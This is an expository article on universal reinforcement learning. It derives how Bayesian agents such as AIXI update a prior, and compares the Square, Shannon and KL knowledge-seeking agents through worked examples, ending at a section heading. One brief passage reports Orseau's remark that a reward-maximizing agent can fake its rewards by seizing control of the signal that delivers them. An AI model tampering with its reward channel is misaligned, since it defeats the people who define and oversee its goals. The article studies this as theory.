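# Agents that maximize information gain, and why their initial priors lose influence

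## Background: how a Bayesian agent learns about an unknown environment

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose only goal is to learn about its environment. The model comes from universal reinforcement learning, a branch of AI theory about agents that initially know almost nothing about the world they act in. The agent starts with a prior, a list of weights for how plausible it finds each environment it considers, and forms all its later beliefs by revising those weights as it gets evidence. The choice of prior is partly arbitrary, because two designers could pick very different ones and neither could show the other to be wrong. If the agent never stops learning, this choice mostly does not matter in the end, although some parts of the prior survive any amount of exploration. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt,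 2024) is a textbook on the field.

### The loop of action and percept

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions drive the motors in its limbs and wheels. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.

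A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history. An environment, written $\nu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. The true environment is written $\mu$.

Both rules may depend on everything that has happened since the first step. Most work on reinforcement learning makes the simplifying assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains all that the agent needs for a good decision. Without that assumption, the agent may never meet the same situation twice, and parts of the world may stay hidden from it. It may also fall into a trap, a situation that it cannot leave. The setting described here still assumes that the agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This assumption suits a chess program better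 than a robot whose own computer is part of the world.

### Weights, evidence and the mixture

The agent does not know $\mu$. It considers a countable set of environments, called the environment class $M$, and gives each environment $\nu$ in it a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The theory assumes that $\mu$ is in $M$. An environment outside $M$ has prior weight zero, and no evidence can raise that weight, so it is safest to make $M$ very large. A common choice is the class of all computable environments, which Leike defends on the grounds that current physics, including quantum mechanics and general relativity, is computable.

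To predict the next percept, the agent averages the predictions of all the environments in $M$, each with its current weight. The result is the mixture $\xi$:

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_{\nu \in M} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones, the posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid hae) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the weighted average over all environments, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. A deterministic environment's weight drops to zero at its first wrong prediction, while a stochastic environment keeps some weight as long as it gave the percept a nonzero probability.

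In an invented example, an agent faces a box with a lever and a lamp and has two hypotheses about it. Pulling the lever lights the lamp 90% of the time under $\nu_1$ and 30% of the time under $\nu_2$, and the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. The mixture probability that the lamp lights is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the agent pulls the lever and the lamp lights, the weight of $\nu_1$ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and that of $\nu_2$ falls to 0.25. The mixture probability of light on the next pull is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the lamp had stayed dark on the first pull, the weight of $\nu_1$ would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125.

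Before the pull, the agent expected its weight on $\nu_1$ to become 0.75 with probability 0.6 and 0.125 with probability 0.4. The probability-weighted average of these is 0.5, its starting weight. In general, under the agent's own beliefs, the expected value of a future weight equals the current weight (the posterior weight is a martingale). The agent therefore cannot expect to become more convinced of $\nu_1$, but it can expect its beliefs to change, and to change more after some actions than others. Knowledge-seeking agents choose actions by how much they expect their beliefs to change.

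In the same example, a few observations can outweigh a strong prior. Each flash of the lamp multiplies the odds of $\nu_1$ against $\nu_2$ by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so an agent that began at 999 to 1 against $\nu_1$ would favor it after seven flashes in a row. But the agent gets this evidence only if it pulls the lever. If the box also had a button, and both environments assigned the same probabilities to what happens when the agent presses it, pressing the button would never change the odds.

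### The universal prior and AIXI

A class as large as all computable environments needs a systematic way to assign weights. The standard one goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on this machine. The universal prior gives $\nu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so an environment whose shortest program has 30 bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 20. Simpler environments get more weight, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but every environment in the class gets some.

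The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, because program length varies between machines. A world that takes 20 bits to describe on one machine may take 200 on another. The invariance theorem says that changing the machine alters $K$ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. But this constant can be large. If it is 100 bits, an environment's weight may change by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

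This is tolerable for an agent that only predicts. Leike shows that for computable sequences, the total number of wrong predictions over an infinite future is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. A bad machine makes that program longer, which delays accurate prediction but doesn't prevent it. The problem is more serious for an agent that also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, the best-known agent built on the universal prior.

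Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and the idea was to join two theories that each solved half of the problem. As *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* sets out, decision theory finds the best action when the agent already knows the true probabilities, as in backgammon. Solomonoff's theory learns unknown probabilities, but only where the learner cannot influence events, as with the weather. AIXI puts the learned mixture in the place of the known probabilities. It is the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward under $\xi$, where $\xi$ is the mixture that the universal prior produces:

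$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi, \qquad V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big]$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the $\gamma_k$ are discount weights with remaining sum $\Gamma_t$, discussed below. To find the best action, AIXI searches a tree of each possible action, each percept that might follow, the best action after that percept, and so on. Along each branch, it updates its posterior weights on the environments using the imagined percepts. AIXI therefore values information to the extent that it expects the information to earn reward later. It will try an unfamiliar action if the possible later reward justifies the reward it gives up now.

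No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls incomputability the "big crux" of both AIXI and its associated measure of intelligence. Researchers use AIXI as an idealized limit against which to compare other agents.

The discount weights are there because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. The agent counts a reward at step $k$ at the weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the part of that total that still lies ahead at step $t$. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carries nearly all of the agent's discounted concern, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$:

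$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

With geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, the next 29 steps carry 95% of the remaining weight, whether the agent is at step 10 or step 10 million. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the remaining weight at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and 95% of it falls in the next $19t$ steps, which is 1,900 steps at step 100 and 19,000 at step 1,000. This second agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observe in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that people generally do too.

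The difference affects what any agent can achieve. A policy is asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best achievable value whichever environment in $M$ is the true one, either with probability 1 (the strong form) or on average over time (the weak form). For deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that a weakly optimal policy exists under geometric discounting and that none exists under $1/(k(k+1))$. Under the second discount, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so its stretches of exploration must grow at the same rate, and the average loss from exploring does not go to zero.

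### Measuring uncertainty and changes of belief

To pursue knowledge as a goal, an agent needs a number for it. Two quantities from information theory supply the ingredients. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$\text{Ent}(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy of the agent's weights on the lamp box was 1 bit when the weights were 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.81 bits when they were 0.75 and 0.25.

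The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For the new weights against the old ones, this is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the old weights against the new ones, it is about 0.21 bits.

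The information gain of a percept is the KL divergence of the agent's posterior from its earlier beliefs. In the lamp example, this equals the fall in entropy, 0.19 bits, because the agent started with equal weights. With unequal starting weights, the two can differ. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of only 0.1 on $\nu_1$, and the lamp lights. The weight of $\nu_1$ goes up to 0.25, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits, so the agent has learned something but is less sure than before. The KL divergence is 0.13 bits, and it is positive whenever the weights change.

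### Actions taken and actions not taken

A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of what it actually does. Leike proves this in a strong form. For any $\mu$ in $M$ and any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history grows. The value that the agent expects from its own policy converges to the value it really gets. The proof rests on the positive weight of the truth. Since $\mu$ is one of the terms in the mixture, $\xi$ gives every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so the mixture can fall behind the truth by a fixed factor and no more. The result needs no special exploration and holds for any prior that gives $\mu$ positive weight.

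This result covers only on-policy predictions. Counterfactual predictions, which concern what would follow from actions the agent does not take, need not become accurate. In the example of the box with a lever and a button, consider two possible environments in which the button behaves the same way but the lever behaves differently. If the prior odds between them are 4 to 1 and the agent only presses the button, the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million presses, and the agent's beliefs about the lever still come entirely from its prior.

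A brief test is also not always enough for an agent to learn which environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter use a pair of environments with two actions, up and down. In the first, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0. In the second, up gives the same reward, but down starts to give 1 once the agent has chosen it enough times in a row. An agent that tries down only in shorter stretches receives the same rewards in both. To tell them apart, it must keep choosing down through many steps that give no reward, when up would have given ½ each time.

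A reward maximizer may never make that commitment. If it underrates an alternative policy, it has no reason to follow that policy and so never discovers the error. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI retains the bias of its prior indefinitely. Under their most extreme construction, the dogmatic prior, AIXI expects disaster if it departs from a given policy, so it follows that policy as long as it expects the rewards to stay above a small threshold. An unlucky choice of universal machine could in principle have the same effect. No accepted definition of a "natural" machine excludes such a choice, though it is reasonable to doubt that anyone would make it by accident.

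### Where knowledge-seeking agents came from

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Orseau (2010) disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result from AIXI to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

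A year later, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed a different kind of agent, partly because of that failure and partly because AIXI depends on rewards. Some "teacher" has to define those rewards, so an agent that relies on them is not fully autonomous. Orseau's agent has no rewards and aims only to explore its whole world optimally. The paper places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" because it acts, as AIXI does, but its only goal is to predict. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), added that a definition of general intelligence that relies on a teacher is arguably incomplete.

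In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau further argued that an agent can fake its rewards by seizing control of the signal that delivers them, but can't fake knowledge this way because it already knows whatever it would plant in the environment. An agent whose goal is to explore also faces no dilemma between exploration and exploitation, because exploring already serves its goal.

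Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI, the Bayesian reward maximizer, only in their utility function. They keep the same class, prior, mixture and tree of imagined futures, but replace the reward with a measure of what the agent learns.

The choice of information measure matters. Orseau's 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it could mistake randomness for information and, in Orseau's example, watch a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced it with an agent that maximizes expected information gain, measured by KL divergence. This agent does not count noise as information, and it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

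## Three measures of what an observation teaches: squared, Shannon and KL

A knowledge-seeking agent (KSA) needs a utility it can compute from its own beliefs, and researchers have proposed three. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA value percepts to which the mixture $\xi$ gave a low probability, while KL-KSA values percepts that change the agent's weights on environments. In a deterministic world, improbable percepts are also informative, because an agent that knew the environment could predict everything. In a noisy world they may not be, since the roll of a fair die is hard to predict but teaches the agent nothing about which environment it is in.

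The formulas below cover a single step and omit the history $h$ and the action $a$, so $w(\nu)$ and $w(\nu \mid e)$ are the weights of $\nu$ just before and after the percept $e$. An agent that plans several steps ahead applies the same measures to sequences of percepts.

### The three utilities

Orseau introduced the Square and Shannon agents in 2011. Their utilities are

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)$$

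The squared and Shannon utilities both rise as the agent assigns the percept $e$ a lower probability $\xi(e)$. The Shannon utility is the surprisal of $e$, a standard quantity in information theory. A percept with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits.

The Square and Shannon utilities treat rare percepts very differently. The Square utility always lies between −1 and 0, so a one-in-a-thousand percept (−0.001) is worth almost as much as a one-in-a-million percept (−0.000001). The Shannon utility of a percept is its surprisal, which is about 10 bits for the first and 20 bits for the second. John Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, plots both utilities and shows that they are much alike for probabilities above one half. The Shannon utility grows without limit as the probability approaches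 zero. Strictly, this violates the thesis's general definition of a utility agent, which requires a bounded utility, but it is harmless in a single step because the average surprisal of $N$ possible percepts cannot exceed $\log_2 N$.

KL-KSA is the 2013 agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter. Its utility is the information gain of the percept:

$$u_{\text{KL}}(e) = \text{KL}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,w\big) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

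For KL-KSA, a percept that leaves all the weights unchanged has zero utility, however improbable it was. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares formal models of curiosity and related motives, defines KL-KSA this way. Leike, and Aslanides and colleagues, instead define the utility as the fall in the entropy of the weights, which has the same expected value. Leike also calls Shannon-KSA "entropy-seeking" and KL-KSA "information-seeking".

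The agent has to choose its action before it knows which percept will follow. It therefore averages the utility over all possible percepts, each weighted by $\xi(e)$:

| Agent | Expected utility of an action |
|---|---|
| Square-KSA | $-\sum_e \xi(e)^2$ |
| Shannon-KSA | $-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2\xi(e) = \text{Ent}(\xi)$ |
| KL-KSA | $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ |

The agents are named after these expressions. The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws from $\xi$ would match, so Square-KSA picks the action for which a match is least likely. Shannon-KSA picks the action whose result has the highest entropy under the agent's predictions.

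Aslanides and colleagues apply the Square and Shannon utilities to the probability of the whole history, while *AIXIjs* applies them to the probability of the latest percept. When the agent looks one step ahead, both versions lead to the same choice, because the probability of the whole history is the probability of the past times that of the next percept, and the past is the same whichever action the agent takes now. Over several steps, the Shannon utilities of the single percepts add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence, but the Square utilities don't add up in this way because probabilities multiply.

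### Why expected gain is a divergence from the mixture

The expression for KL-KSA in the table needs a proof. Aslanides and colleagues credit the result to Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis of 2013. By definition, the expected information gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}] = \sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

Bayes' rule says that $w(\nu \mid e) = w(\nu)\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, and the product $\xi(e)\,w(\nu \mid e)$ outside it is $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. Putting both into the formula and changing the order of the sums gives

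$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

The result expresses expected information gain, which is defined by beliefs about environments, in terms of predictions of percepts. $\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ is the average extra surprisal from predicting with $\xi$ when $\nu$ is true. Expected information gain is therefore how much worse the agent expects its predictions to be than if it knew the environment. If every environment in the class makes the same prediction for an action, the mixture makes it too, so each divergence is zero and the agent learns nothing about the environment from that action. If any environments with positive weight disagree, the expected gain is positive.

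This quantity is the mutual information between the percept and the environment, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* writes it that way. Mutual information is symmetric, so the agent learns as much about the environment from the percept, on average, as it would learn about the percept from knowing the environment.

### How surprise splits into learning and noise

A percept can be improbable under $\xi$ for two reasons, as Aslanides and colleagues point out. The agent may be uncertain which environment it is in, or the environments may themselves be random. A short derivation from Bayes' rule separates the two exactly. Since $\log_2 \big(w(\nu \mid e)/w(\nu)\big) = \log_2\nu(e) - \log_2\xi(e)$, averaging both sides over the posterior weights and rearranging gives

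$$-\log_2\xi(e) = \text{KL}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,w\big) + \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid e)\,\big(-\log_2\nu(e)\big)$$

A percept's surprisal is thus its information gain plus its surprisal within the individual environments, averaged over the agent's updated weights. This average is never negative, so a percept's information gain can never exceed its surprisal.

Taking the expectation under $\xi$ gives the corresponding split for an action:

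$$\text{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi) + \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{Ent}(\nu)$$

The entropy of the agent's prediction equals the expected information gain plus the expected noise. Shannon-KSA maximizes this entropy, while KL-KSA maximizes only the expected information gain. In the earlier example, the lamp lights after 90% of pulls in one environment and 30% in the other. An agent that gives the two environments equal weight predicts light with probability 0.6, and this prediction has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Of this, 0.675 bits is expected noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the environment, and 0.296 bits is the expected information gain.

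In a deterministic environment every probability is 0 or 1, so there is no noise. If the whole class is deterministic, Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA assign the same value to every action. The derivation shows that they also agree on each percept. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to eight deterministic environments and sees a percept that only two of them predicted. The percept had probability 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. It leaves two of the eight environments, so the information gain is also 2 bits.

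Square-KSA has a similar split, which also follows from a short derivation. After adding 1 to its expected utility to make the numbers positive,

$$1 - \sum_e\xi(e)^2 = \sum_e \text{Var}_w\big(\nu(e)\big) + \sum_\nu w(\nu)\Big(1 - \sum_e\nu(e)^2\Big)$$

where $\text{Var}_w(\nu(e))$ is the variance of the predicted probability across environments. The variance terms measure disagreement between environments, and the rest is noise. In a deterministic class the noise disappears, and Square-KSA looks only for disagreement.

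Even in deterministic environments, where Square-KSA does seek knowledge, it may choose a different action from the other two agents because it does not measure knowledge in bits. If ten such environments are equally likely, one action might split them into two groups of five, each with its own percept. Another might produce the same percept in seven of them and a different percept in each of the remaining three. Two percepts drawn independently would differ with probability 0.5 for the even split and 0.48 for the uneven one, so Square-KSA chooses the even split. The entropies are 1 bit and 1.36 bits, so Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA choose the uneven one.

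### A sensor and a die

A small invented example shows how the agents behave differently once there is noise. Two environments are equally likely and differ only in a sensor, which reads 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The agent can read the sensor, roll a fair four-sided die, flip a fair coin, or press a dead button that always has the same result.

The mixture gives each sensor reading a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the reading has an entropy of 1 bit. Within each environment the reading has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because even an agent that knew the environment would mispredict the reading one time in ten. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the expected information gain. The identity gives the same number, since the divergence of either environment from the mixture is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531. The die's 2 bits of entropy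 are all noise, so its expected information gain is zero.

| Action | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the dead button | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Read the sensor | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Flip the coin | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Roll the die | −0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA roll the die, and KL-KSA reads the sensor. Rolling the die changes nothing about it, so Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA choose to roll again at every later step. After a million rolls, they still give each environment a weight of 0.5.

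Taking away the die would help only briefly. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are at first indifferent between the sensor and the coin. If they read the sensor once and it shows 1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture assigns probability 0.82 to another 1. The entropy of the next reading drops to 0.680 bits, while the coin's stays at 1 bit. These agents prefer the coin as soon as they have learned something from the sensor.

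*AIXIjs* generalizes the weakness by showing that an adversary can stop Square-KSA or Shannon-KSA from exploring by adding a noise source with enough equally likely percepts. Each percept is then so improbable that the agent gains more utility from watching the source than it could from exploring, and it ends up "hooked on noise". For example, a Shannon-KSA agent with equal weights on 1,024 environments starts with an entropy of 10 bits. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, the agent can expect to learn at most 10 bits in its whole life. A screen of 100 pixels, each randomly black or white, gives it 100 bits of utility in every frame. The Square utility cannot exceed zero, but this limit gives little protection. A fair three-sided die scores −0.33, which is higher than any sensor with only two readings can score, since the maximum for such a sensor is −0.5.

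In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that one could regard the 2011 agent's addiction to noise as "self-delusion", a term that normally applies to agents that tamper with their own inputs. This agent doesn't tamper with its inputs, and it correctly calculates that the noise is unpredictable. The problem is that it uses unpredictability as a stand-in for knowledge.

KL-KSA may still observe random-looking sources, because it may be unsure whether they are random. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to the possibility that the die is loaded and always lands on 4, and 0.9 to a fair die. A roll then has an expected information gain of 0.23 bits. Any result other than 4 rules out the loaded die, and the expected gain of further rolls is then zero. A large environment class contains many such hypotheses about hidden patterns, so KL-KSA may watch static for some time before it moves on.

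The expected gain from a real source of information also shrinks as the agent uses it. After the first reading of 1, the sensor's expected gain drops from 0.531 to 0.211 bits. If the box had a second, equally reliable sensor for an unrelated question, KL-KSA would now turn to that one. This fits what Orseau told Muehlhauser while finishing the KL-KSA paper with his coauthors. Orseau expected the agent to leave a source of information from time to time, explore elsewhere, and return later, rather than be a "monomaniac".

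*AIXIjs* describes Shannon-KSA as closely related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "curiosity learning", in which an agent gets utility from making progress in compressing its data. However, pure noise has high entropy but cannot be compressed, so an agent that values progress in compression has no reason to keep watching it. In this respect, Schmidhuber's idea is closer to KL-KSA.

The thesis also calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", and the prior can greatly change how much an agent expects to learn. An agent with equal weights expects to gain 0.531 bits from the sensor, but one that begins at 999 to 1 in favor of either environment expects only about 0.0025 bits. An agent that is almost certain expects to learn almost nothing, even if it is wrong. KL-KSA still reads the sensor in this example, because every alternative has an expected gain of exactly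 zero and reading the sensor gives up no reward.

### Fall in entropy or change of belief

For a single percept, the KL form of information gain and the fall in entropy differ by

$$\text{KL}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,w\big) - \big[\text{Ent}(w) - \text{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid e))\big] = \sum_\nu \big(w(\nu \mid e) - w(\nu)\big)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

This follows from writing out the definitions and cancelling. The right-hand side is positive when the percept moves weight toward environments the agent had thought unlikely. Its expected value is zero because the expected posterior weight of each environment equals its current weight, so the two forms have the same expectation whenever the entropies are finite. With equal starting weights, the logarithm is the same for every environment, so the two forms are also equal for each percept.

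The lamp box shows the difference when the agent starts with a weight of only 0.1 on the environment in which the lamp lights 90% of the time:

| Result of the pull | Probability | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lights | 0.36 | −0.342 bits | 0.133 bits |
| Lamp stays dark | 0.64 | 0.353 bits | 0.085 bits |
| Expected value | | 0.103 bits | 0.103 bits |

The entropy form gives a negative number when the lamp lights, and it can give zero even when the agent's opinion completely reverses. If an agent starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two sensor environments and then reads 0 twice, its weights become 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy does not change, so the entropy form gives zero, while the KL form gives 2.54 bits.

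When an agent adds up its KL gains over successive steps, the total can differ from the KL gain between its first and final weights. If an agent with equal weights reads 1 and then 0, its weights go from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5. The two steps have KL gains of 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which total 1.268 bits, even though the agent ends with the beliefs it started with. Comparing the final weights directly with the first gives zero, as does adding the two changes in entropy. These discrepancies also cancel in expectation.

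Because KL-KSA chooses actions by their expected gain, it acts the same way under either definition. The choice would matter more for an agent that judged its actions by the gains it actually received. The entropy form would penalize such an agent whenever it learned that it had been overconfident. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) uses the KL form for Inq, a reward maximizer that explores more when it expects to learn more. There, the KL form compares the posterior at the end of a plan with the posterior at its beginning.

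The KL form also has a technical advantage when there are infinitely many environments. Some priors over an infinite class have infinite entropy, and the fall in entropy is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The KL gain of a percept remains finite because it cannot exceed the percept's surprisal. But the expected total KL gain over an unlimited future may still be infinite. Leike notes that KL-KSA can avoid this with either discounting or a prior of finite entropy. Shannon-KSA needs discounting, because a noise source supplies new entropy forever.

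### When the probabilities do not add up to 1

All of this assumes that $\xi$ is a proper probability distribution, which the universal mixture is not. Its environments are computer programs, and a program may stop or run forever without producing another percept. No general method can identify all such programs in advance, so the mixture includes them. Its probabilities for the next percept therefore sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that no percept comes. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

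*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can mislead Shannon-KSA even if the environments contain no ordinary noise. Its example has two equally likely environments and two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After $\alpha$, each environment returns a percept with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends. The percept is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so it identifies the environment. After $\beta$, both environments return 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end, so the agent learns nothing.

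Two percepts are possible after $\alpha$, and the mixture gives each a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.432. Only one percept is possible after $\beta$, with a probability of 0.5, so the formula yields 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5. Shannon-KSA therefore prefers $\beta$, even though the agent learns nothing from it.

Leike and Hutter remedy this by normalizing the mixture, that is, dividing the probabilities of the possible next percepts by their sum. The two percepts after $\alpha$ then have probabilities of 0.5 each and an entropy of 1 bit. The single percept after $\beta$ has probability 1 and an entropy of zero, so the agent now chooses $\alpha$. The normalized universal prior predicts as well as the original and is still limit computable, which means that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the right value.

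KL-KSA would choose correctly in this example without normalization. After $\alpha$, a percept that identifies the environment has a 0.1 chance of occurring and gives 1 bit of information, so the expected gain is 0.1 bits, compared with zero after $\beta$.

Treating the end of the environment as one more percept makes the probabilities sum to 1 again, but it makes the problem worse for Shannon-KSA. The entropy after $\alpha$ becomes 0.569 bits, and the entropy after $\beta$ becomes a full bit, because the environment is equally likely to end or continue after $\beta$. That probability is the same in both environments, so the agent is again attracted to noise. Normalization works because it removes this coin flip from the calculation. It also leaves out that $\alpha$ ends the environment nine times out of ten, which makes no difference to an agent that looks one step ahead but would matter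 to one that planned for later learning.

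## How a universal knowledge-seeking agent plans, and what it is proved to learn

Comparing the expected information gain of single actions is enough to choose between a sensor and a die, but it works poorly when the agent must travel somewhere or open something before it can observe anything new. KL-KSA therefore judges whole plans by how much it expects its beliefs to have changed by the end. Shannon-KSA also judges whole plans, but by their total expected surprisal. Either agent is universal if its class of environments includes every computable one.

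### From one percept to a whole plan

Suppose KL-KSA has the history $h$ and looks $m$ steps ahead. In principle it plans as follows:

1. It lists every policy for the next $m$ steps. A policy may prescribe different second actions after different first percepts, so it is a branching plan and not a fixed list of actions.
2. For each policy, it works out every sequence of $m$ percepts that might follow. It uses the mixture $\xi$ to find the probability of each sequence, and it updates its weights along the way.
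3. At the end of each branch, it computes the KL divergence of the weights there from the weights it has now.
4. It averages these divergences over the branches, each weighted by its probability.
5. It picks the policy with the highest average and takes that policy's first action. Once the real percept arrives, it updates its weights and plans again.

The average in step 4 is the information-seeking value of the policy. Leike defines it in an equivalent form, which extends the one-step identity to whole plans:

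$$V^{\pi,m}_{\text{IG}}(h) = \sum_{\nu \in M} w(\nu \mid h)\,\text{KL}_m(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi \mid h)$$

Here $\text{KL}_m$ compares the probabilities that $\nu$ and $\xi$ give to the next $m$ percepts when the agent follows $\pi$. A plan has high value if the environments the agent still finds plausible give different probabilities to the percepts that would follow. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) calls an $m$-step plan that maximizes expected information gain an "expedition".

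The list in step 1 soon becomes enormous. With three actions and two percepts, there are 27 two-step policies, 2,187 three-step policies and about $10^{488}$ ten-step policies. The agent doesn't need the list. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) prove in *Planning to Be Surprised* that information gain is additive in expectation. The expected gain over a whole plan equals the expected gain up to any intermediate step plus the expected gain from there to the end. This holds because the logarithm of final weight over initial weight splits into one logarithm for each part, and because the expected final weight, given what the agent has observed by the intermediate step, equals the weight at that step.

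The agent can therefore work backward from the last step. Write $g(a \mid h)$ for the expected one-step gain of action $a$, and $V^m(h)$ for the best value that $m$ steps can achieve, with $V^0 = 0$. Then

$$V^m(h) = \max_a\Big[g(a \mid h) + \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,V^{m-1}(hae)\Big]$$

Planning ten steps ahead with three actions and two percepts now takes about $6^{10}$, or 60 million, branches. This is far fewer than $10^{488}$, but the number still grows exponentially with the horizon, so Sun and colleagues call long look-ahead infeasible without approximation.

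The recursion has the same form as the one for a reward maximizer, but unlike rewards, information gains add up only on average. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples from a three-outcome distribution and found that the sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence of the current beliefs from the prior went up and down. The agent can still treat gains as rewards when it plans, because planning uses only expected values.

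### Why one step of look-ahead fails

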